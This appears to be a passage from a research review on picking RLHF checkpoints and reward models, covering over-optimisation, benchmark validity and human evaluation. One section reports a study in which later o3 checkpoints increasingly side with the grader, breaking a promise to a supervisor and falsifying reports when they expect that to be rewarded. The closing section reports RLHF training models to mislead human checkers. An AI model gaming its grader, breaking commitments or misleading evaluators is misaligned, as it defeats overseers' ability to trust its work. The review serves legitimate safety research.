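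If the proxy score rises throughout, as it did in the experiments, a developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest training reward will keep checkpoint 5, the same one as a developer who always keeps the last, at a regret of 0.77. The last checkpoint was hard to beat in supervised fine-tuning, but after a long run against a flawed reward model it could be the worst of the later candidates.

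A few outside ratings might show where the peak is, which the proxy's own scores can't. Dividing the reinforcement-learning formula by d gives a straight line in log d, so ratings at two distances are enough to estimate both constants. In the example, perfect ratings of checkpoints 1 and 3 would put the peak at exactly 4.06. If the rating of checkpoint 3 were 0.1 too low, the estimate would move only to about 3.7, and the developer would still choose checkpoint 2. A team could therefore have people rate only a few widely spaced checkpoints and estimate the peak from the fitted curve, provided the formula fits its run.

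Developers who use a KL penalty still have to choose a checkpoint. In these experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Larger proxy reward models did help, because their smaller β made the gold score peak later and higher. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance.

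Another option is to stop near the peak, collect new comparisons, train a new reward model and continue. If the constants stayed the same and the distances added up, k equal stages would give

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

In the example, one stage to d = 8 gives 0.64, and two stages of 4 give 2.03. These values are predicted from the fitted curve, not measured in an experiment, and the researchers expected the prediction to fail if the stages became too short.

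The study's main weakness is that it used another reward model's score as its measure of true quality. People can also prefer responses that only look right, and the experiment omits this source of error. With real users, quality might peak earlier than the ratings do.

### Choosing by training reward, held-out reward or uncertainty

Training reward measures correctness more directly when it comes from an answer checker. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* compared several rules for picking checkpoints from such runs. It trained three models of about a billion parameters or fewer on three sets of maths problems, with three random seeds each. Every run lasted 1,000 steps and produced ten checkpoints.

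The table compares the paper's own uncertainty rule with the average training reward over the 100 steps before each save, the average reward on held-out problems, and the last checkpoint. The figures are test accuracy in percent on four maths benchmarks, averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set.

| Rule | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
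| Training reward | 38.3 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| Held-out reward | 38.2 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 19.8 | 18.5 |
| Last checkpoint | 37.6 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Training reward on uncertain problems | 39.1 | 6.7 | 10.5 | 23.1 | 19.9 |

Picking a checkpoint by training reward or by held-out reward gave slightly worse results than using the last checkpoint. The differences are too small to rank the three methods, but they match the finding from supervised fine-tuning that held-out questions may not help a developer pick a better checkpoint than the last one. The held-out problems came from the same sources as the training problems, and most of the test problems were harder, so held-out reward may have measured progress on the wrong kind of problem.

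The uncertainty rule looks better. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.2 points, but nearly all of that lead came from two benchmarks. One was MATH-500, which the researchers had also used to set the share of uncertain problems that the rule keeps. The other was AMC 2023, which has only 50 questions, so the rule's 2.8-point lead there amounts to one or two questions. The average lead on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench was under 0.2 points. The rule is easy to try because it uses only the training logs, but it needs to be tested on larger models with the share of problems kept fixed in advance.

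### Later checkpoints that follow the grader

The over-optimisation curves describe policies that drift toward responses the reward model scores too highly. Newer work has found that a model can also learn to reason about the grader, meaning whatever scores its responses, and aim for a high score. The reward doesn't reveal this as long as what the model expects the grader to reward matches what its developers want, because a model aiming for either one behaves identically.

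Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the two copies write different code, the difference shows whose supposed preference the model follows.

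The researchers repeated this for three features of coding style and for every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. That took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three. The checkpoints' preferences among those three changed comparatively little, so the later ones hadn't simply become more responsive to any authority. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

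They also tested a higher-stakes choice, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy's documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing (%) | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty (%) |
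|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The late checkpoint looks more honest than the earlier one when both believe the grader rewards honesty, but much less honest when both believe it rewards finishing. A developer who chose by a test that obviously measures honesty could therefore pick the late checkpoint for honesty that disappears when the model expects a different reward. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

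These results come from a single run, and the invented documents may have affected behaviour in ways the researchers didn't anticipate. They checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one authority, and it usually identified the right authority, though less reliably for the model trained to please users. They also didn't measure whether the late checkpoint was worse for users overall, so the results show a growing risk in choosing by reward but not how much harm it would cause.

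Reading the models' reasoning would have helped only a little in catching this. The models sometimes wrote openly about what a grader would want, and on tests designed to bring out the behaviour, Højmark and colleagues found such reasoning in 30% to 32% of transcripts from the two checkpoints they examined. A reader would quickly learn that both reasoned about graders, but counting those passages would have shown almost no difference between the checkpoints.

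## Tests of whether benchmark scores identify good reward models

A developer can score a reward model on a benchmark in a small fraction of the time a training run takes. Several studies have tested whether the reward model with the best score also produces the best policy. Benchmark scores identify weak reward models and predict best-of-n results well, but two reward models with nearly equal scores can produce very different policies.

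### How a benchmark tests a reward model

On most benchmarks, a reward model earns a point for scoring the right response above the wrong ones, and a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 1. Plausible wrong responses are hard to find. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues told language models to put subtle errors in some of their answers, then labelled an answer only if two LLM judges agreed on whether it was accurate. In another domain, they added unusual constraints that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter u, to the prompts. A third domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether a reward model scores "red" and "green" about equally and both well above a wrong answer.

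The best reward model in the 2025 paper averaged 84.1% across the six domains. It scored 98.4% at telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones but only 66.3% on the unusual constraints, so a developer whose users give precise instructions should look at the score for each domain.

### Best-of-16 sampling and training runs

To test RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had one language model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of skills such as maths, coding and factual recall. They used each of 113 reward models to pick one response per prompt, and measured how good the picks were. The quality of a reward model's picks correlated with its RewardBench 2 score at 0.87. By the gain formula from selection theory, a developer who chose the top scorer from a random handful of these reward models would get 87% of the gain from a perfect choice.

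Developers seldom choose from a random handful, though. They usually consider only reward models near the top of the table, where the scores differ less, and this lowers the correlation. Suppose the scores on a shortlist vary only $u$ times as much as the scores in the full set. If the scatter around the trend stays the same, a correlation of $r$ falls to

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

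With $u$ = 0.3, a correlation of 0.87 falls to 0.47. The benchmark would still help the developer choose from the shortlist, but would bring only about half the benefit of a perfect choice.

Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting model with each of 17 reward models and averaged each resulting policy's scores on nine tests. The starting model scored 54.1. A comparable model scored 60.3 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all produced policies at about the DPO model's level. For each reward model, the researchers reported the best checkpoint from several training settings,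 which may have hidden some differences in how easy the reward models were to use.

Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy had different starting points, even when the difference was subtle. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct are both versions of the same pretrained Llama model, yet top-scoring reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve a Tulu 3 policy at all. Performance also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. Scores on other benchmarks didn't predict these failures either. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

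### Why a perfect ranking can still train slowly

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them, because each update raises the probability of a response according to how far its score exceeds the average for that prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the effect of these gaps. Their main quantity is reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the responses the policy is likely to write:

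$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response from the policy $\pi$, and $\bar r(x)$ is the average score for that prompt.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a policy gives one of three responses to a prompt, each a third of the time.

| Response | True quality | Score from reward model A | Score from reward model B |
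|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Bad | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.1 |

Reward model A ranks all three pairs correctly, and B gets one pair wrong. In this example, each training step multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score for that response, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The average quality rises from 0.5 to 0.503 after one step with A, and from 0.5 to 0.667 after one step with B. Training with A would take 53 steps to reach the quality that training with B reaches in one.

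Multiplying A's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example. But a real reward model may give widely different scores to fluent text and gibberish, and nearly equal scores to the responses a competent policy writes. Standardizing its scores across all kinds of text would then leave the useful gaps between those responses small. Some algorithms, such as GRPO, instead divide by the spread of scores within each prompt. That would remove the difference in the example, but with real reward models it would also magnify any random errors in the nearly equal scores.

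Razin and colleagues proved that low reward variance slows training, however accurate the reward model is. The minimum time to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the minimum ten times longer. This applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

They then trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with several reward models, using a strong public reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The table shows two reward models trained on the public model's judgments, a version of the public model with the gaps between its scores narrowed, and the public model itself.

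| Reward model | Variance on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| "True" reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The reward model that ranked responses perfectly but scored them close together raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than training directly on the "true" reward. After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

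The negative figure comes from a handful of reward models, including one that the researchers deliberately built to be accurate and slow, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. In longer runs, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell, as is usual with over-optimisation. High variance can also make a bad reward model worse. Among four public reward models, the one with the lowest score on the original RewardBench had the highest variance for every policy. The reward it gave rose the most during training, but true quality did not rise to match. Which of the four was best depended on the policy, so no single ranking could have been correct for every developer.

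A developer can compare candidate reward models with little effort by sampling about ten responses per prompt from the policy being trained, putting the models' scores on a common scale, and checking how widely each model spreads them. The table shows why the responses should come from that policy. Apart from the two perfect reward models, the one with the best accuracy on other models' responses was among the worst on the responses it would score in training.

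*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a wrong score usually has little effect if the policy almost never produces the response, or if the score is below the policy's current average. An error can even help when the policy produces a middling response more often than the best one. Training can then get stuck on the middling response for a long time, and scoring it too low avoids this. Reward model B makes this kind of error in the example. Shang and colleagues also tested versions of the usual accuracy measure that count harmful errors more heavily. These typically predicted the quality of the trained policy better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

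### Checking the metrics against human votes

Both of these teams measured policies with automated scores, whereas Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored them with nine popular reward models. For each reward model, they paired its top-scored response to each prompt with one picked at random from its ranking, then trained a copy of Llama on those pairs with DPO. All nine policies had the same prompts, sampled responses and training method, so only the reward model's scores differed.

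The researchers put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous responses, and collected 12,190 votes in six days. The original Llama model scored 1178 on the site's Elo-like scale. The table shows how far five of the trained policies scored above or below it. Each policy's score has a 95% interval of about 10 points either way.

| Reward model used in training | Its size (billions of parameters) | Policy's lead over the original Llama model (points) |
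|---|---|---|
| Athene | 70 | +38 |
| Athene | 8 | +31 |
| InternLM2 | 7 | +26 |
| InternLM2 | 20 | −5 |
| Nemotron-4 | 340 | −6 |

The best policy would beat the worst in about 56% of comparisons. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from, though given the uncertainty in the votes, they may have been equally good. Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy, and InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model produced a higher-scoring policy than its 20-billion-parameter one.

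Frick and colleagues then looked for metrics that could have predicted these scores. The best was simple accuracy at predicting which of two responses a person had preferred, measured on 16,038 earlier votes. Its correlation with the Arena scores was 0.77. Judging each reward model by its weaker categories, such as maths or hard prompts, raised the correlation to 0.80 at best, perhaps because a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. The researchers also used each reward model to rank 20 chatbots. How closely this ranking matched the human one had almost no correlation with the quality of the policy trained with that reward model.

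Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena results. The researchers had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the scores had a narrow range, and some models may have scored high because their developers had tuned them to that benchmark. Malik and colleagues also found signs of such tuning when they compared outside reward models with their own.

Nine reward models are too few to show which metric is best, because a correlation of 0.77 across nine models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also tried many combinations of metrics and categories, so chance probably inflated the highest correlations. DPO is also a mild test of a reward model, because the policy learns from a fixed set of responses and has less chance to find new ones that the reward model overrates.

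### Two reward models with similar scores and opposite results

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a benchmark that failed to predict a collapse. The paper compares two generative reward models, which write out reasons before judging which response is better.

| | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 (%) | 74.7 | 74.1 |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 pairs (%) | 88.5 | 87.9 |
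| Accuracy on PPE-Preference (%) | 65.1 | 65.2 |
| Right verdict for the wrong reasons, HelpSteer3 (%) | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| Right verdict for the wrong reasons, RewardBench 2 (%) | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| Right verdict for the wrong reasons, PPE-Preference (%) | 62.4 | 36.9 |

A developer would have no reason to prefer one reward model, Qwen3-14B or RRM-32B, over the other based on accuracy. Lai and colleagues used each to train a copy of the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests.

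The last three rows of the table suggest why. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the better response is sympathetic but also has bullet points. A reward model that scores this response higher because of the bullet points is counted as correct, but a policy trained on its scores may learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy.

To count such cases, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the reward model's reasons matched it. They gave credit only if both the verdict and the reasons were right. This stricter score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone.

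Those correlations come from only a few reward models, and the policy that collapsed may have strongly affected them. Some of the reward models had also been trained to give reasons that a checker would accept. The stated reasons may not be what drove a verdict, and there can be more than one good reason to prefer a response. Still, the check revealed a difference that three benchmarks did not. People could do the same check on a small scale by reading the reasons for 50 correct verdicts from each reward model. At rates of 59% and 40%, they would expect to find about 30 bad explanations from one and 20 from the other. A gap that large would show up in most samples of this size. The method works only for reward models that write reasons, because ordinary ones output only a number.

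### Forecasting the effect of a new reward model

Developers often want to know what would happen if they replaced their current reward model with a new one. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate this without a training run. The developer uses the current policy to generate about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts, then scores every response with both reward models. For any countable feature, such as headers, the developer checks whether responses with more of it gained more score from the switch.

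Here is an example for one prompt, again with made-up numbers.

| Response | Headers | Old score | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 |

The average response has 3 headers and gains 0.1. For each response, multiply its distance from the average number of headers by its distance from the average gain. The four products are 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 1.2, and their mean, the covariance, is 0.55. It is positive, so the forecast is that the policy will use more headers. If the new reward model had raised every score by the same amount, the covariance would be zero and the forecast would be no change. Averaged over all prompts, the forecast is

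$$\Delta s_f \approx \kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}_x(f,\; r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\big]$$

where $f$ is the feature, $\Delta s_f$ is the change in its average amount, and $\kappa$ sets how far the policy moves in a given number of steps. The sign of the forecast needs no past data. To predict the size, the developer has to estimate $\kappa$ from an earlier change to a reward model.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with 54 training runs. They made eight edited copies of a reward model, each with planted preferences for or against headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources, and used an unedited copy as a control. They ran 200 more steps of reinforcement learning on each of six partly trained policies, once with each of the nine reward models. They fixed every forecast before the runs began.

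Two of the eight edits made responses so long that many hit the length limit, so the researchers excluded those two edits under a rule they had written in advance. For the other six, the forecast correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes in the planted features where that direction was the same across the six policies. It explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length, compared with 50% for a simpler method that measured how much the score dropped when a program deleted a feature. The simpler method failed mainly on length, because responses with more headers also tend to be longer.

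The 82% somewhat overstates how well the forecast works, because the researchers fitted $\kappa$ to the same runs. They also tested the forecast on three real upgrades, replacing the reward model with one trained on more data or from another model family. With $\kappa$ fixed beforehand, the forecast explained 66% of the change, which is a better guide to how it would perform in everyday use.

Developers usually care more about whether a switch would improve the policy than about how many headers it would add, so Wang and colleagues also forecast over-scoring, which they call rent. This is the gap between the reward model's score and the average score from two stronger reward models. Between steps 20 and 30, the forecast ranking of the six edits closely matched their actual effects on over-scoring, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the correlation was −0.77, meaning the forecast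 had the order mostly reversed.

A short trial run would have failed in the same way, because the actual ranking at step 25 was also nearly the reverse of the ranking at step 200. Most of the late change happened because the stronger reward models' scores fell. The policies that moved furthest from their starting point, measured by KL divergence, tended to end with the most over-scoring, and edits that penalised headers moved policies furthest. Using GRPO instead of the original training algorithm didn't prevent the reversal.

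The three real upgrades stayed in the same order up to step 200, and all three reduced over-scoring and raised quality, as forecast. This is encouraging because choosing between finished reward models is more like making a real upgrade than planting a preference. But three upgrades is a small sample, and all the tests used one small policy with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers advise developers to track the KL divergence and repeat the calculation at a later checkpoint, because the covariance may have grown, shrunk or changed sign by then.

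### What reading adds

Reading top-scored responses is an obvious way to find features worth counting, but there is little direct evidence of how well people do it. In the closest studies, a language model does most of the reading and people check some of its work.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, examined what a reward model scored too highly. It used pairs of responses to the same prompt that two stronger reward models scored almost equally but the reward model under study scored very differently. An LLM judge described the difference in 228 such pairs. Five features appeared mainly in the over-scored responses: structured formatting, bulleted key points, closing summaries, lists of outside resources, and disclaimers.

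The researchers tested these suspicions by using a program to delete one feature at a time and rescoring the response. Formatting accounted for 35% of the growth in over-scoring when both the policy and the reward model came from Qwen, but for at most 4% with a reward model from Llama. The suspicion about closing summaries was mostly wrong, since in most combinations the stronger reward models valued them more than the reward model under study did. A person who read the same pairs could easily have made the same mistake, because reading shows which features go with high scores, but not whether those features cause the scores or deserve them.

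Even a deletion test can mislead if it removes features one at a time. In the forecasting study, deleting headers and bold text lowered the reward model's score by 0.17 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03. Deleting both lowered it by 0.49, more than twice the sum of the separate drops. Apparently, either kind of formatting alone was enough to get most of the reward for formatting.

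Formatting and length together explained at most half of the over-scoring. The rest included faults that depend on what a response says. The two reward models from Qwen and Llama were both 79.8% accurate, but their policies learned opposite bad habits. The researchers asked each policy ordinary factual questions, as well as questions about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist.

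| Policy | Factual questions left unanswered (%) | Invented details about nonexistent things (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reinforcement learning | 10 | 83 |
| Qwen, trained with the Qwen reward model | 10 | 97 |
| Qwen, trained with the Llama reward model | 67 | 17 |
| Llama, before reinforcement learning | 21 | 95 |
| Llama, trained with the Qwen reward model | 10 | 100 |
| Llama, trained with the Llama reward model | 98 | 30 |

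The policies trained with the Llama reward model typically told users how to look up the answer. A person who asked ten simple questions would almost certainly notice this, but the accuracy score did not reveal it. Invented answers about imaginary novels or laws are harder to spot by reading, because they look good and specific unless the reader knows that the novel or law doesn't exist. The usual training prompts rarely ask about such things, so someone has to suspect the fault and write prompts that bring it out. A program or an LLM judge can then count the results.

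Flattery also needs a special test. Wang and colleagues asked the same factual questions with and without a hint that the user believed a wrong answer. Both reward models gave about the same score whether or not the response followed the hint, while the stronger reward models scored responses that followed it much lower. But reinforcement learning didn't make the policies more likely to follow the hint, since neither reward model gave higher scores for doing so. A fault that a reward model doesn't penalize may therefore matter less than one it rewards, and a reader who finds flattery among the top-scored responses would need to compare them with lower-scored responses to tell which kind of fault it is.

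Once someone has named a fault, a metric can usually measure it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures style biases by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the symbols that make text bold. Length is the easiest to track. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes training a policy with reward models of different sizes. The developers could see on a graph, without reading the responses, that rewards from the 7-billion-parameter model rose largely because responses grew longer, while the 72-billion-parameter model kept length much more stable.

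Software can also help find the fault. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses, then filtered them by testing how altering the responses changed the scores. This left six likely faults, including needless elaboration, prestigious-sounding language, and numerical statements of uncertainty. A person could read 50 pairs in an afternoon, but no one seems to have tested whether people would find the same six faults. The filtering step would also be useful for checking faults that human readers suspect.

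A character count can't show whether a response is too long. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which two corrections for length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) avoids part of this problem by testing reward models on pairs where a person preferred the shorter response, although the other was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that chooses the longer response in these pairs is probably favouring length or formatting over what the user wanted. The test still depends on human votes, and people also like long, well-formatted answers.

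## Studies of people judging model outputs

Machine translation has the longest record of people ranking language systems by reading their output. Each year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects translations from competing systems, and people rate them. Researchers also judge automated metrics by how closely they reproduce the human ranking. This assumes the human ranking is correct, but professional translators later disagreed with much of the 2020 ranking.

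### Crowd workers, professionals and metrics

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) evaluated ten sets of translations from English into German and ten from Chinese into English. People wrote three of the German sets and two of the English ones, and machines produced the rest. Six professional translators for each language pair read the translations in full documents next to the original text. They marked up to five errors in each segment (usually a sentence) and classed each error as major, such as a mistranslated verb, or minor, such as a clumsy phrase. A major error usually added 5 points to the segment's score and a minor one added 1, so lower scores were better.

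The original WMT raters were crowd workers for English and a mix of researchers and translators for German. One set of German translations was a deliberately free rewording of a human translation. The WMT raters ranked it last of ten, while the professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation system. The WMT raters also ranked one human translation into English last of nine, and the professionals ranked it second of ten. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations because those are easier to rate.

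The researchers also collected ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 from new crowd workers and from a separate group of professionals. The table takes every pair of machine systems and shows how often each method put them in the same order as the professionals' error marks. For the metrics, the share comes from the average of Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order:

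$$\text{share in the same order} = \frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

| Method | Into German, 21 pairs (%) | Into English, 28 pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original WMT ratings | 67 | 64 |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | 90 | 57 |
| Average automated metric | 82 | 72 |
| Separate professionals, 0–6 scale | 95 | 98 |

In both languages, the average metric agreed with the professionals better than the original WMT ratings did. The new crowd workers beat the average metric for German but did little better than chance for English. With only seven or eight systems per language, differences of a few points mean little, but the professionals' lead in English is large.

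The metrics did much worse when the researchers added the human translations to the comparison. The average share of correctly ordered pairs fell to 56% for German and 58% for English, although the professionals had ranked every human translation above every machine one. A metric can apparently order similar systems fairly well and still give too low a score to a better translation of a different kind. Metrics may therefore be more reliable for choosing among checkpoints from one run than for choosing between models with very different training.

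Professional ratings are also noisy. On individual segments, the error marks and the professionals' 0–6 ratings correlated at only about 0.5. The two methods agreed at the system level because averaging removed most of the noise. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a ranking close to their full one (a τ of 0.9) would take 951 ratings per system for German and 3,720 for English. Most people who read samples from a checkpoint read far fewer.

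### Later evaluations of translation metrics

Modern translation metrics are language models trained on human ratings. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested Google's metric on pairs of translations after deliberately damaging one translation in each pair. The table shows how often two versions of the metric gave the undamaged translation the better score.

| Damage | 2023 version (%) | 2024 version (%) |
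|---|---|---|
| Whole translation repeated | 38 | 99 |
| Part of the translation missing | 58 | 96 |
| Fluent but unrelated text | 88 | 99 |
| Final punctuation missing | 66 | 82 |

The 2023 metric usually failed to penalize translations that repeat themselves, although a person would notice the repetition at once. The 2024 version did much better after the team added synthetic examples of several faults to its training data. People who read outputs can therefore help improve a metric by finding faults it misses.

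Juraska and colleagues left out some crowd ratings from 2021 and 2022 because including the 2021 ratings had made the metric worse and the quality of crowd ratings was declining. They also got better results without the professionals' error marks from 2020, which Freitag and colleagues had treated as the standard. Even careful human ratings can apparently differ from year to year.

The team used human ratings to choose the metric's checkpoint. It gave three-quarters of the weight to accuracy on individual segments and one-quarter to accuracy on whole systems, because system accuracy was noisier and a chance spike in it could otherwise have determined the choice.

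Metrics are less trustworthy for evaluating translation systems that use them to choose among candidate outputs. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automated ranking might favour such systems, and said that the human ranking would replace it.

### What careful readers do differently

Professionals in the translation study could compare each translation with its source. The WMT crowd workers who rated translations from Chinese saw a human translation instead of the Chinese text, so a correct translation with different wording could look wrong to them. Someone judging a chatbot's summary without the original article also can't check it against its source. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that some errors become visible only across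 sentences, for example when a name changes halfway through a document.

Marking errors also makes readers justify their scores. A reader who dislikes an unusual phrase has to say what is wrong with it, and Freitag and colleagues think this helped the professionals avoid penalising free translations. Forecasters in the experiment by Petropoulos and colleagues similarly chose better when they answered specific questions about the data. Counting only the major errors gave almost the same ranking of translation systems as the full score, so a team with little time could reasonably ask its readers to mark only major errors.

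Raters should not know which model wrote a response. Freitag and colleagues hid the systems' names and put the systems in a different random order for each rater. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) gave participants different descriptions of the models they used, and found that ratings reflected participants' expectations more than the models' performance. A developer who has waited two weeks for a new checkpoint has strong expectations, so hiding the names probably matters even more in a vibe check than in a study with paid raters.

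A reader can judge the tone of a response in seconds, but checking its claims may take far longer than reading it. In the question-answering study described below, evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), which most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read.

### Choosing which examples people read

Since careful reading is expensive, it helps to choose examples that are likely to separate the candidates. If two checkpoints give the same response to a prompt, reading it can't show which is better. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, compared several ways of finding more useful examples. One of them scores every response with an automated metric and prefers prompts on which the M models' scores vary most:

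$$\text{usefulness}(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(s_m(x)-\bar s(x)\big)^2$$

Here $s_m(x)$ is the score of model m's response to prompt x, and $\bar s(x)$ is the average score for that prompt. If three checkpoints all score 0.9, the prompt's usefulness is zero. If they score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, it is 0.06, and a person should read that prompt first. Another method uses item response theory, which was developed in educational testing to identify exam questions that separate strong students from weak ones. A third method selects the prompts on which the models' outputs differ most in content.

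Choosing examples by differences in content worked best in tests on nine language pairs from WMT 2023. The methods gave the same ranking as randomly chosen examples with about 70% as many human ratings. This is a modest improvement. With the same number of ratings, it would reduce the standard error of a comparison by only about 16%.

When people read outputs to find errors that a metric misses, selecting examples by that metric's scores can hide those errors. If invented facts don't affect the score, prompts on which only one checkpoint invents facts may show no variation in score and never be selected. Selecting by differences in content partly avoids this. Either method also exaggerates how much two checkpoints differ in ordinary use, so a team should add some random prompts before estimating how many users would notice the difference.

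### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Human judgement can also fail because training has made the outputs harder to judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check answers from models before and after RLHF. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers checked these answers, with three minutes per question. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators didn't know which model had written an output, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct decisions.

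The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated the simple tests that evaluators wrote in a pilot study. The false-positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, measured on questions that both the earlier and later models got wrong.

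| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF (%) | False-positive rate, before → after RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after RLHF, but the models hardly became more accurate. Someone choosing between the two checkpoints by human approval would have picked the later one, mistaking higher approval for higher accuracy. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance.

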